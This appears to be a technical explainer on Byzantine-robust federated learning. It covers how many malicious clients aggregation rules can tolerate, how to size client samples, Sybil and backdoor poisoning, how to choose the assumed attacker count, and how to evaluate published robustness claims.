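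The goal is for communication to bring the honest clients closer to their original mean, measured by the average squared distance. This is a modest requirement, because clients that ignore every message already keep that distance unchanged. It also gives a natural meaning to the threshold κ = 1, which was arbitrary for a trusted server.

Even this goal is out of reach for any guarantee based only on connectivity and b, unless the connectivity is greater than 2b.

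### The proof with three placements of attackers

The proof uses a network of three groups with m clients each. All clients within a group are linked to one another, and each client also has k neighbours in each of the other two groups. All links have weight 1. One group is malicious, but the honest clients don't know which.

1. Suppose the first two groups appear to the first to hold 0, and the third appears to hold 10. If the third group is malicious, every honest client holds 0 and is already at the honest mean, so the first group must stay at 0.
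2. If the second group is malicious instead, the first group sees the same messages. It must therefore stay at 0 in this case too.
3. Now let the first group hold 0 and the second hold 10, both honest. The malicious third group behaves towards the first as if it held 0, and towards the second as if it held 10. Each honest group sees one other group that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so both stay where they are.

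Communication has achieved nothing. Each honest client has k malicious neighbours, so b = k. To find the connectivity, we can assign 1 to each client in one honest group and −1 to each client in the other. The mk links between the groups each have a squared difference of 4, which adds up to 4mk. The squared distances of the 2m clients from the mean add up to 2m, so the ratio is 4mk/2m = 2k. Gaucher and colleagues prove that no other choice of numbers gives a smaller ratio, so the connectivity is exactly 2k = 2b.

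With m = 33 and k = 5, each honest client has 37 honest neighbours and only five malicious ones, yet no algorithm can guarantee an improvement. Adding more honest neighbours within each group doesn't help, because there are too few links between groups. The attack relies on equivocation, so signatures could expose it if clients pass on what they receive.

When k = m, the network is complete. The n − f honest clients then have a connectivity of n − f, and each has f malicious neighbours, so b = f. The connectivity exceeds 2b only if n − f > 2f, or n > 3f, which is the one-third limit.

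The condition is harder to meet in sparse networks. If all weights are 1 and the honest network isn't complete, its connectivity can't exceed the number of honest neighbours that any honest client has. Every honest client must therefore have more than 2b honest neighbours, but that isn't sufficient, as the example with 37 shows. If 100 clients form a ring and one is malicious, the other 99 form a chain with a connectivity of about 0.001. The condition requires a connectivity above 2, so it gives no guarantee against even one attacker.

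Gaucher and colleagues point out that, for any connectivity of at most 2b, their theorem shows that some network fails, not that all networks with that connectivity do. A guarantee that uses other properties of a particular network could therefore allow more attackers.

### How close practical rules come

In the rules that Gaucher and colleagues analyse, each client computes the differences between its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, combines those differences robustly and moves its vector by the result. Applying a robust average directly to the neighbours' vectors would give a biased estimate in a sparse network, where a client's neighbours may not represent all clients.

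Their preferred rule shortens the longest differences. If all weights are 1, a client finds its 2b-th longest difference and shortens every longer one to that length. The guarantee holds if the connectivity exceeds 4b, twice the theoretical minimum. On a complete network, this means n > 5f, so the rule tolerates just under one fifth of clients being malicious.

| Rule on a complete network of 100 clients | Condition | Largest f |
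|---|---|---:|
| Limit for all algorithms | connectivity > 2b | 33 |
| Clipping with knowledge of who is honest | connectivity > 2b | 33 |
| Practical clipping | connectivity > 4b | 19 |
| Dropping the longest differences of total weight b | connectivity > 8b | 11 |
| Repeated trimmed mean | n > 3f | 33 |

The clipping rule in the second row is only a theoretical benchmark, because it requires clients to know who is honest, and a client that knew this could ignore everyone else. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule of the kind they study can reach the limit on every network. The repeated trimmed mean reaches it on a complete network, by the argument given above for messages that arrive on time. That argument requires every honest client to receive the same honest values, so it doesn't extend to sparse networks.

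If clients can't wait for all their neighbours, practical clipping still works when the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. The condition becomes connectivity > 8b, which lowers the limit on a complete network from 19 to 11.

A designer has to check these conditions without knowing where the attackers are. If all weights are 1, removing f clients lowers the connectivity by at most f. The condition for practical clipping is therefore met if the connectivity of the whole network exceeds f + 4b.

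Each round of gossip brings the honest clients closer together but also lets the attackers shift the honest clients' mean a little further. In a poorly connected network, agreement takes many rounds, and the accumulated shift can leave the honest clients farther from the original mean than they were at the start.

Gaucher and colleagues tested the rules by training on MNIST over a network with a bottleneck. The network had two groups of 13 honest clients, and each client was linked to everyone in its own group and to eight clients in the other. The connectivity was 16, so practical clipping had a guarantee for up to three malicious neighbours per client, and no guarantee based on connectivity was possible for eight or more. The tests used between one and eleven malicious neighbours per client.

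They also designed an attack for such networks. It divides the honest clients into the two groups between which gossip evens out differences most slowly, then pushes those groups apart. This attack damaged three competing rules more than two earlier attacks did, but practical clipping withstood it well. The rule that drops the longest differences failed before the theoretical limit, as its weaker guarantee suggests. Each training experiment used only one random seed, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

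## Turn the limit for all clients into one for each round

A server with thousands of clients usually collects updates from only a few of them in each round. If malicious clients outnumber honest ones in that sample, they control the aggregate, even if most of the server's clients are honest. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* warns that a single such round can destroy the whole training run.

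The risk is greatest when the server samples one client per round, because that client alone determines the new model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah and colleagues note that the chance of never picking a malicious client in T rounds is (1 − f/n)ᵀ. With one malicious client among 100 and 1,000 rounds, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. For a 99% chance of avoiding malicious clients over the same number of rounds, no more than about one client in 100,000 could be malicious.

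### How large the sample must be

Larger samples vary less. Allouah and colleagues prove that every round is safe with probability at least c if

m ≥ ln(T/(1 − c)) / D(b/m, f/n),

where

- m is the number of clients the server samples in each round,
- b is the number of malicious clients in a sample that the aggregation rule tolerates,
- f/n is the malicious share of the whole population,
- T is the number of rounds, and
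- D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when x = y and grows as the two fractions move apart.

The tolerated fraction b/m must lie between f/n and one half. The proof first shows that the chance of drawing b or more malicious clients in one round is at most e^(−mD). The chance that this happens in at least one of T rounds is therefore at most Te^(−mD), and keeping this below 1 − c gives the formula.

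Suppose that 10% of a large population is malicious and all 1,000 rounds must be safe with 99% confidence. Then ln(T/(1 − c)) is ln(100,000), or 11.51. Since m appears on both sides, it is simplest to try values. For m = 25 and b = 12, D(0.48, 0.1) is 0.468 and the right-hand side is 24.6, so 25 clients are enough, and no smaller sample satisfies the formula.

Some systems need malicious clients to stay below one third of each sample, for example because the honest clients' data differ with B = 1. The smallest sample is then 61 clients, at most 20 of whom can be malicious.

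Exact binomial probabilities give smaller samples:

| Requirement in every round | Sample size from the formula | Exact sample size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fewer than half malicious | 25 | 19 |
| Fewer than a third malicious | 61 | 43 |

With 25 clients per round, the true chance of a malicious majority in at least one of the 1,000 rounds is about 0.02%, far below the permitted 1%. Part of the gap arises because the proof rules out samples with exactly b malicious clients, which the aggregation rule can handle. If the proof allowed them, the same bound would give 21 clients per round instead of 25.

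The sample size depends on the malicious share of the population but hardly on the total number of clients, so populations of 10,000 and 10 million need the same sample size. The number of rounds also has little effect. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million raises the formula's result only from 25 to 39.

### The limit for 100 clients

In a small population, sampling without replacement helps the server, because each malicious client it draws leaves fewer of them for the rest of the sample. The number of malicious clients in the sample then follows a hypergeometric distribution. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, sampling 15 per round is enough for an honest majority in all 1,000 rounds with 99% confidence.

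The same calculation gives the largest number of malicious clients among 100 for a given sample size:

| Clients sampled per round | Largest f for an honest majority | Largest f if fewer than a third may be malicious |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 29 | 17 |
| 100 | 49 | 33 |

Sampling half of the clients therefore lowers the limit from 49 to 29, even with a rule that tolerates any honest majority.

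### The smallest safe sample and the point of diminishing returns

Increasing the sample by one client can make it unsafe. In the example with 10% malicious clients, 25 satisfies the formula but 26 does not, because the rule can still tolerate only 12 malicious clients, which is now a smaller fraction. Allouah and colleagues therefore give a threshold above which some setting of b always works:

ln(4T/(1 − c)) / D(1/2, f/n) + 2, with the fraction rounded up.

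This is 28 in the example. They also prove that uniform sampling fails if the sample is smaller than this by more than a constant factor. That constant is loose, so for these numbers the theorem rules out only samples of three or fewer, while the exact calculation rules out all samples up to 18.

A sample that is barely safe gives poor accuracy, since the rule has to allow for almost half of the updates being false. The trimmed mean's robustness coefficient for a sample is κ = b/(m − 2b). The next table uses the smallest b that satisfies the formula in the same example:

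| Clients sampled | Malicious clients allowed for (b) | Share of the sample | κ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 12 | 48% | 12 |
| 28 | 13 | 46% | 6.5 |
| 61 | 20 | 33% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 27 | 27% | 0.59 |
| 389 | 71 | 18% | 0.29 |
| Everyone | 10% of all clients | 10% | 0.125 |

With 25 clients, the trimmed mean keeps a single value in each coordinate. Going from 25 to 61 clients reduces κ by a factor of more than 12, but going from 100 to 389 only halves it.

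The 389 in the table is Allouah and colleagues' second threshold. To calculate it, they multiply the larger of 1/(1/2 − f/n)² and 3n/f by ln(4T/(1 − c)), round up, and add 2. Above this threshold, b/m is within a constant factor of f/n, so a larger sample can reduce the lasting error caused by malicious clients by at most a constant factor. The threshold can exceed the total number of clients, so a system of 100 clients with 10 malicious ones would have to sample all 100.

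### Tests on handwriting and photographs

Allouah and colleagues tested small samples of clients on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. The server used nearest neighbor mixing and the trimmed mean for 500 rounds. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. Their threshold formula gives 57 clients per round for 99% confidence.

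In the test, the attackers set every model parameter to zero whenever a sample contained more malicious clients than the rule tolerated, so the results are weak evidence of how much damage real attacks would do in an unsafe round.

They then reduced the number of malicious clients to 15 and used the sample sizes from their formula, 26 for FEMNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10, which they trained for 1,500 rounds. They set b to 11 and 13. The formula as stated would give 12 and 14, but the extra margin in the proof also covers the lower values. They ran four attacks on each dataset.

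In another test, they varied the number of training steps that clients take before sending an update from 5 to 35. More steps improved accuracy under the stronger attacks. Each honest update then averages more gradients, so there is less noise that an attacker could use to disguise a malicious update. The FEMNIST runs in this test had 30 malicious clients and sampled 26 clients per round, well below the threshold of 57. The exact probability that malicious clients would make up half or more of the sample in at least one of the 500 rounds was about 6%.

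### When a theorem assumes that every sample is safe

*Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2021) assumes that malicious clients make up less than a third of the sample in every round. The server uses one of the spectral filters described earlier, whose guarantee requires at least two thirds of the updates to be honest and close together. The one-third limit comes from this requirement. An earlier version, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), used a different filter and had a limit of one quarter.

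Random sampling can break the assumption. If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 20 clients, seven or more of them are malicious in about one round out of 420. Over 1,000 rounds, this has a 91% chance of happening at least once.

The theorem allows the server to choose any sample of clients. To satisfy the assumption for every possible sample, the total number of malicious clients must be below a third of the sample size, so a server that samples 20 of 100 clients could tolerate only six malicious clients among the 100. Data and Diggavi consider this too pessimistic because unreliable connections make it unlikely that all malicious clients take part at once. But seven malicious clients in a sample of 20 are enough to break the assumption, even if the population contains thousands more clients.

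The assumption is reasonable for very large samples. In the paper's example, the server samples 10,000 of 10 million devices, one million of which are malicious. The chance that at least a third of a random sample is malicious is then below e^(−2000). The paper's calculated failure probability, below one in 10 million for a million rounds, covers only noise in the gradients and takes the malicious share of each sample as given.

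### Clients that drop out

Honest clients also drop out when a phone loses its connection or its battery runs low. If d honest clients fail to reply and all f malicious ones do reply, the condition for an honest majority is the same as for late clients:

n − d > 2f.

For a sample, it becomes m − d > 2b.

A missing update therefore lowers the limit half as much as a false one, but only if the server leaves it out. Data and Diggavi suggest substituting a fixed value when a malicious client sends nothing. If the server also did this for honest clients that drop out, each missing update would become a false one. With 20 dropouts among 100 clients, the limit would be 29 instead of 39.

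The limit is also one third if half of the honest clients drop out in every round and the malicious ones never do. An honest majority then requires (n − f)/2 > f, or n > 3f. The limit depends only on the honest clients' reply rate. Out of 100 clients, it is 44 if 80% of the honest ones reply and 16 if 20% do.

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* gives the general formula for the expected malicious share of the clients that take part:

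f·r / (f·r + (n − f)·h),

where r is the participation rate of malicious clients and h is that of honest ones. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and always reply, while honest clients reply half of the time, the malicious share of the replies is 18% instead of 10%. Putting 18% into the sample-size formula raises the number of replies needed from 25 to 49. If honest clients are online in only one round out of ten, the 10 malicious clients face an average of nine honest ones and usually win.

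### Rounds with very few clients

The same paper, published in 2026, studies systems such as satellite networks, in which the server must use whichever clients are reachable. In its simulation, 15% of 200 clients are malicious and each client has a 2% chance of taking part in a round, so four clients are active on average. In 21% of rounds with at least one active client, 33% or more of the active clients are malicious. If rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round reaches 99% after 20 rounds.

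Adding clients does not always lower this risk. With three active clients, one malicious client is enough to reach 33%, and this happens 39% of the time. With four, two malicious clients are needed, and this happens 11% of the time.

The paper tests two remedies with the coordinate-wise median and a 3% participation rate. In the first, the server skipped every round with fewer than eight active clients. This removed the sudden jumps in error that attacks had caused, but training took nearly 300 rounds to settle. In the second, the server saved updates from successive rounds until it had eight, which gave similar protection without the delay.

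However, eight updates are too few for a guarantee. At least half of them are malicious in about 2% of rounds, so this will almost certainly happen at least once in 300 rounds. For 300 rounds and 99% confidence, Allouah and colleagues' threshold is 37 updates. Collecting that many would take about six rounds at this participation rate, and the oldest updates would be based on an outdated model.

### Clipping changes in the gradient

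Some methods can survive an occasional malicious majority by limiting the damage that one round can do. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, have the server keep a running estimate of the gradient. In most rounds, the server updates it as follows:

1. The server moves the model along its current estimate.
2. Each sampled client computes its gradient at the old and the new model, using the same data, and sends the difference.
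3. The server shortens every difference above a threshold proportional to the distance the model has just moved.
4. It combines the differences with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.

Smoothness ensures that an honest client's difference is at most L times the distance the model moved. If the threshold is twice that bound, the server never shortens an honest client's difference. The threshold also limits what each malicious client can contribute, even if every client in the sample is malicious. As training converges, the model moves less, so malicious clients can do less damage.

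These small errors would still add up, so in each round there is a small probability that the server samples a larger group and computes a fresh estimate from full gradients. This group must contain more than 2f clients so that most of them are honest whichever clients the server picks. With 100 clients, the server can tolerate at most 49 malicious clients if it can occasionally reach 99 clients, and 33 if it can reach only 67. In all other rounds, it may sample a single client.

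Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method with 20 clients, five of them malicious, and samples of four. The malicious clients behaved honestly except in rounds where they had a majority of the sample, which is about 3% of rounds. In those rounds, they pushed the model back towards its starting point. The model converged to the exact optimum with clipping but stayed near the start without it. Every client had the same data, so the test did not cover the harder case where clients' data differ.

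Allouah and colleagues point out that when clients' data differ, the final error is inversely proportional to the probability of a large round, so making large rounds rare increases the error. To keep computation comparable to ordinary training, this probability has to be about one divided by the number of data points per client. The error can therefore be very large when clients have a lot of data.

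Malinovsky and colleagues also propose a simpler version for neural networks, in which the server clips the difference between each client's vector and the previous aggregate. It withstood the same attack on MNIST when clients' data differed, but they have no proof for it.

### Keeping absent clients in the vote

The server can also prevent malicious majorities by reusing what absent clients last sent. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), clients send their momentum, a running average of their gradients, and the server stores the latest vector from every client. In each round, it replaces the sampled clients' vectors with new ones, shrinks the others slightly because they are getting old, and applies a robust rule to all n vectors. At most f of these vectors are malicious, whichever clients are sampled.

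In principle, this restores the limit for the full population, 49 out of 100, but the proven limit is much lower. In Otsuka and colleagues' example with identical data and exact gradients, the malicious share must be below 1/(600(1 − p)), where p is the participation rate. They call this condition mild because the bound does not tend to zero as p does, but at a participation rate of 10% it allows no malicious clients in a system of 100. With noisy gradients, the condition becomes less strict as training gets longer.

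The method did far better in experiments than this limit suggests. Otsuka and colleagues trained image classifiers with 25 clients, five of them malicious, under five attacks. With 10% of clients participating, each round had two or three clients on average. Methods that applied a robust rule only to the sampled clients collapsed during the first pass through the data. The new method kept training and had the highest final accuracy in most settings, ahead of the simpler version of Malinovsky and colleagues' clipping method. It did poorly with some aggregation rules, and nobody has tested an attack designed to exploit the stored vectors.

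The theorem also assumes that every client takes part in the first round, which is hard to arrange when the clients are phones. Storage can also be a problem, because the server would have to keep about four terabytes of old vectors for a million clients and a model with a million parameters.

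## Choose the assumed number of attackers and test it

Most robust rules require the designer to set the number of malicious clients to allow for, and the limits given so far apply when that number is correct. The server can't count the attackers, so the designer has to guess. Let f be the true number of malicious clients and f̂ the assumed number.

### Guessing too low or too high

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server uses the trimmed mean, which discards the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest values in each coordinate. The 90 honest clients all send 1 and the malicious ones send −509. With f̂ = 10, the server discards every malicious value and returns 1. With f̂ = 5, five malicious values remain, and averaging them with the 85 remaining honest values gives −27.3. The attacker can move this result any distance by changing the −509.

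With f̂ = 30, the server also returns 1. But a high setting causes errors when honest clients disagree. Suppose 60 honest clients and all the malicious clients send 1, while the other 30 honest clients send 0. The mean of the honest values is 0.67. With f̂ = 10 the server returns 0.75, but with f̂ = 30 it discards all the zeros and returns 1.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that both problems are general. If f̂ is below f, a rule that is robust against f̂ malicious clients may have no finite κ, and training can diverge. If f̂ is at least f, the guarantee holds, but no rule can have a κ below

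f̂/(n − f − f̂).

This equals the earlier bound of f/(n − 2f) when the guess is right, and the trimmed mean attains it here too. The proof is the same as for a correct guess, except that the attack now costs the server the f̂ lowest honest values instead of the f lowest. For 100 clients, 10 of them malicious:

| Assumed number (f̂) | Values kept per coordinate | κ | Worst-case error in honest standard deviations |
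|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 90 | none | unlimited |
| 10 | 80 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 49 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.09 |

Overestimating the number of attackers is safer than underestimating it, because assuming three times the true number doubles the worst-case error, while assuming half the true number leaves the error unbounded. Still, setting f̂ to 20 can shift the aggregate by half a standard deviation of the honest updates even when there are no attackers. The coordinate-wise median needs no f̂, but with 100 clients it is identical to the trimmed mean in the last row, so it always has the largest of these finite errors.

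The same paper tested the trade-off by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. Either none or four of them were malicious and sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy with the trimmed mean:

| Assumed number | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 66% | 10% | 10% |
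| 3 | 78% | 52% | 26% | 11% |
| 4 | 78% | 48% | 76% | 55% |
| 7 | 78% | 43% | 74% | 44% |

Assuming one attacker too few was enough to ruin the model. Assuming too many lowered accuracy only slightly when clients had similar data, but by up to 22 percentage points when their data differed strongly.

When clients' data differed greatly and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the rule discarded the attackers' noise as extreme values in place of some honest ones. An attacker who sent values within the honest range would not have this effect.

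### How many attackers are plausible?

Research on attacks and defences often assumes that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is unrealistic for large consumer systems. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a botnet that nobody has detected, or compromise a popular app. They would then have to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the training software. Someone who could reach a double-digit percentage, such as an insider at the app's maker, could probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against that.

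"Back to the Drawing Board" puts the realistic share of malicious clients at no more than 0.1% if attackers can only tamper with training data, and 0.01% if they control the updates their clients send. At 0.01%, false updates reduced the accuracy of plain averaging on CIFAR-10 only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Robust rules lost less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

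Plain averaging did well because most rounds contained no attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of the population malicious, the server selects an attacker about once every 200 rounds. But Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached in any round, so a model that an attacker later destroyed would still count as accurate. The result therefore supports plain averaging only if the server can recognise a damaged model and return to an earlier one.

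Their estimate also assumes that the operator can keep out fake clients. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, consider systems where the operator can't. They assume that an attacker can rent hacked devices for $1 each, and that 1% of those devices run the target app. Controlling 100 real clients then costs $10,000, while 112 fake ones cost $112. They also consider a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients and uses their data to generate realistic data for the fake ones.

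They tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 clients, 25 of them sampled per round, and the coordinate-wise median:

| Malicious clients | Cost | Highest accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10%, all fake | $112 | 49% |
| 10%, all real | $10,000 | 33% |
| 20%, all fake | $251 | 33% |
| 20%, five real and 244 fake | $500 | 11% |
| 20%, all real | $20,000 | 11% |

Five real clients were enough to make the fake ones almost as damaging as 200 real ones, at a fortieth of the cost.

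Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, recommended testing with random sampling and 1% to 10% of clients malicious. That is at least a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates. The difference matters because few operators have a robust rule available. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer one.

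None of these percentages applies directly to a group of 100 hospitals, where 0.01% is less than one client. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But faulty scanners and mislabelled records can still produce harmful updates. For a small group, it is more useful to base the estimate on which clients could fail together. If 15 of the 100 hospitals use the same software supplier, one compromised release could affect all 15, so f̂ should be at least 15. A server that samples clients must also allow for samples that happen to include a larger share of harmful clients than the whole group does.

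### One attacker with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many clients. Against 100 honest clients, 50 fake ones make up a third of the total and 100 make up half. A limit on the malicious fraction therefore offers little protection if anyone can open an account. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out that an attacker with enough fake clients can overpower any number of honest ones. *MPAF* (2022) notes that a single computer can emulate many phones.

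Requiring a phone number for each account adds little to an attacker's costs. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks what sellers charge for text-message verifications on more than 500 platforms. The verifications typically cost less than 30 US cents each, according to The Jerusalem Post. At that price, an attacker could verify enough accounts to match 100 honest clients for less than $30. These prices are for ordinary online accounts, and a system that also checks the device would be more expensive to attack.

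Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured how fake clients affect a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They divided real patient records among ten simulated hospitals and added fake clients that trained on similar records with the outcomes reversed. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 for guessing:

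| Defence | 5 fake clients (33%) | 10 fake clients (50%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain averaging | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Identity check, then averaging | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum worked while fake clients were a minority and failed when they made up half, as the theory predicts. Tertulino and colleagues gave the trimmed mean and Krum the true number of fake clients as far as each rule allowed, so they didn't test what happens when someone guesses that number wrong.

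*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* proposed FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose past updates resemble one another. It worked here because the fake clients behaved alike. In another test, five fake clients sent random vectors with independent noise added. These vectors resembled one another less than the honest hospitals' updates did, so FoolsGold removed the honest hospitals instead, and the score fell to 0.46.

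For the identity check, an authority such as a licensing board issues a digital credential to each real hospital, and the server ignores everyone else. This kept out all the fake clients, even when they made up 60% of participants. The check fails if an attacker can deceive or bribe the authority, and it can't stop a real hospital from sending bad updates. When the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, the score fell to 0.41 with averaging but stayed at 0.89 with the median. A system therefore needs both the identity check, which prevents one attacker from counting as many clients, and the robust rule, which limits the damage from real clients that turn malicious.

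### Testing a limit

To test a limit, researchers add attackers until training fails:

1. Train without attackers to get a baseline.
2. Choose f̂, then raise the true number of attackers in steps until it is well past the claimed limit.
3. At each step, run several attacks with several random seeds and record the worst result.
4. Note where accuracy collapses, and repeat with other values of f̂.

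Most tests use a few standard attacks, which look for different weaknesses:

| Attack | What malicious clients send | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | Their own honest update, reversed | Whether the rule withstands updates that plainly point the wrong way |
| A little is enough | The honest mean with a small shift in every coordinate | Whether false updates can hide within the honest spread |
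| Inner-product manipulation | The honest mean, reversed and rescaled | Whether the aggregate still points in a direction that lowers the honest loss |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest client's update | Whether the rule gives too much weight to one client's data |

*Fall of Empires* (2019) introduced inner-product manipulation. *ByzFL* (2025) describes a software library with the first three attacks and common defences, so researchers can compare rules under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues also ran six attacks at once against 25 clients. Every robust rule they tested did worse with 12 malicious clients, the most that an honest majority allows, than with six.

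A standard attack can be harmless in a particular system. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* reports that the usual formula for the "a little is enough" attack gives a shift of zero when one of four or six hospitals is malicious, so the attacker sends the exact mean. The benchmark excludes these runs from its averages and adds a version of the attack with a fixed shift.

### Why surviving an attack proves little

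Even plain averaging, whose limit is zero, survives some of these attacks. Suppose 10 of 100 clients use inner-product manipulation, each sending −0.5 times the honest mean. The average of all 100 updates is then 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 times the honest mean, so training only slows down. These ten clients could stop training by sending longer vectors.

*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tested attacker shares from 20% to 70%. With up to 30% malicious clients, plain averaging, the geometric median and FoolsGold all exceeded 98% accuracy on MNIST. At 40%, plain averaging reached 93% and the geometric median 88%. These figures show that the attack was too weak to establish whether plain averaging tolerates 30% malicious clients.

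If an attack succeeds with 30% of clients malicious, the method can't guarantee good results at that share, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed. An attacker who knows the defence can also adapt to it. Tertulino and colleagues found that, with half of the clients fake, sending identical random vectors defeated Krum but not FoolsGold, while adding a lot of independent noise defeated FoolsGold but not Krum.

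Easy tasks can also make a weak defence look effective. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) reviewed evaluations of 50 defences and warns that a model trained on a simple dataset may withstand an attack even if the defence contributes nothing. Results can also depend on whether clients take one training step or many before sending an update.

### Damage below the limit

The κ guarantee allows an error proportional to the variance among honest updates, so a large loss of accuracy doesn't necessarily contradict it, even when the number of attackers is below the limit. In Mozaffari and colleagues' test with 10% of clients malicious, a malicious majority in a sample of 25 clients was very unlikely, yet accuracy with the median never exceeded 49%. Shejwalkar and colleagues reached 84% in similar training without an attack. An experiment would contradict the guarantee only if it met all the assumptions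 and still produced a larger error than the guarantee allows.

Some of the damage may also come from missing data. If a hospital with many patients turns malicious, the model loses that hospital's honest data even if the server blocks every false update. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* repeats each run without the malicious hospitals to separate this loss from the harm caused by false updates. The benchmark covers eight aggregation rules and three medical datasets, each from four or six hospitals or regions. Every hospital or region acts as the attacker, both alone and in each possible pair, for a total of 54,214 training runs.

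For skin-lesion images, the largest centre held 53% of the training data. When it attacked, robust rules that count every centre equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 points of accuracy because its data was missing, and 2.3 to 3.8 from the attack itself. Rules that weight centres by their data lost 16.1 to 25.1 points from the attack. For heart disease, rules that count centres equally lost 15.0 to 19.1 points from the missing data, while the attack changed the result by at most 2.6 points. Anyone who compared these results only with the original accuracy would have blamed the aggregation rule for losses that no rule could prevent.

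Backdoors are another kind of damage that most limits don't cover. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer only when an input contains a trigger, such as a few changed pixels. If one in 10,000 test images contains the trigger, getting all of those wrong lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. If honest clients have no such images, the errors don't raise the loss on honest clients' data. A training method can therefore meet its guarantee while the model contains a backdoor.

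*LiBRA* (2026) counted the rounds near the end of training in which each rule accepted an update from at least one of two backdoor attackers. With a one-pixel trigger, Bulyan accepted one in 24 of 90 rounds, while Krum and MultiKrum never did. With a nine-pixel trigger, Bulyan's count fell to five. Accepting an attacker's update doesn't mean the backdoor worked, so a test should also measure how often the trigger succeeds.

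Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on image, text and tabular data. They used 100 clients, at most 10% of them malicious, and sampled ten per round. When clients had similar data and reliable devices, several attacks worked almost everywhere. Under more realistic conditions, results varied widely between datasets, but several attacks still succeeded on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Adding attackers didn't always raise the success rate, which often fluctuated from round to round, so they averaged it over the last tenth of training instead of reporting only the final round. The server used plain averaging, so the results don't show how well robust rules prevent backdoors.

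### A checklist for published claims

1. Did the rule know the true number of attackers? If so, look for results with f̂ too low and too high.
2. Could one attacker register many clients? If so, a limit on the fraction offers little protection.
3. Did plain averaging fail under the same attacks? If it survived, the attacks were too weak to test anything else.
4. Did the researchers design at least one attack against this particular rule?
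5. Did honest clients have different data, and was the task hard enough for an attack to matter?
6. Did the tests go past the claimed limit? If nothing fails there either, they haven't located the limit.
7. Does the baseline leave out the attackers' data?
8. Is the reported accuracy the best of any round, the last one or an average over many? The best round can hide a later collapse.
9. Did the researchers measure backdoors separately? High overall accuracy doesn't rule them out.

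## Change the assumptions if the limit is too low

If a designer expects more malicious clients than the limit allows, they must change one of the assumptions behind it. The server can collect trusted data, return several models, or have clients repeat one another's work. Sometimes the attackers are also weaker than assumed in the theory. However, keeping updates secret from the server, which is a common requirement, lowers the limit.

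### Give the server its own data

With 50 clients at 0 and 50 at 10, the server fails because it cannot tell which group is honest. A few trusted examples could identify the honest group. *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) scores each update by how much it lowers the loss on a small sample at the server, minus a penalty for large updates. The server averages the highest-scoring updates, keeping no more of them than there are honest clients. Each update it keeps then scores at least as well as some honest one, so in principle a single honest client is enough.

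The method in *FLTrust* (2020) compares directions instead. Each round works like this:

1. The server trains the current model on its own data, typically 100 examples, and obtains its own update.
2. For each client's update, it computes the cosine of the angle to the server's update. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The server replaces negative values with 0 and uses the result as the client's trust score.
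3. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

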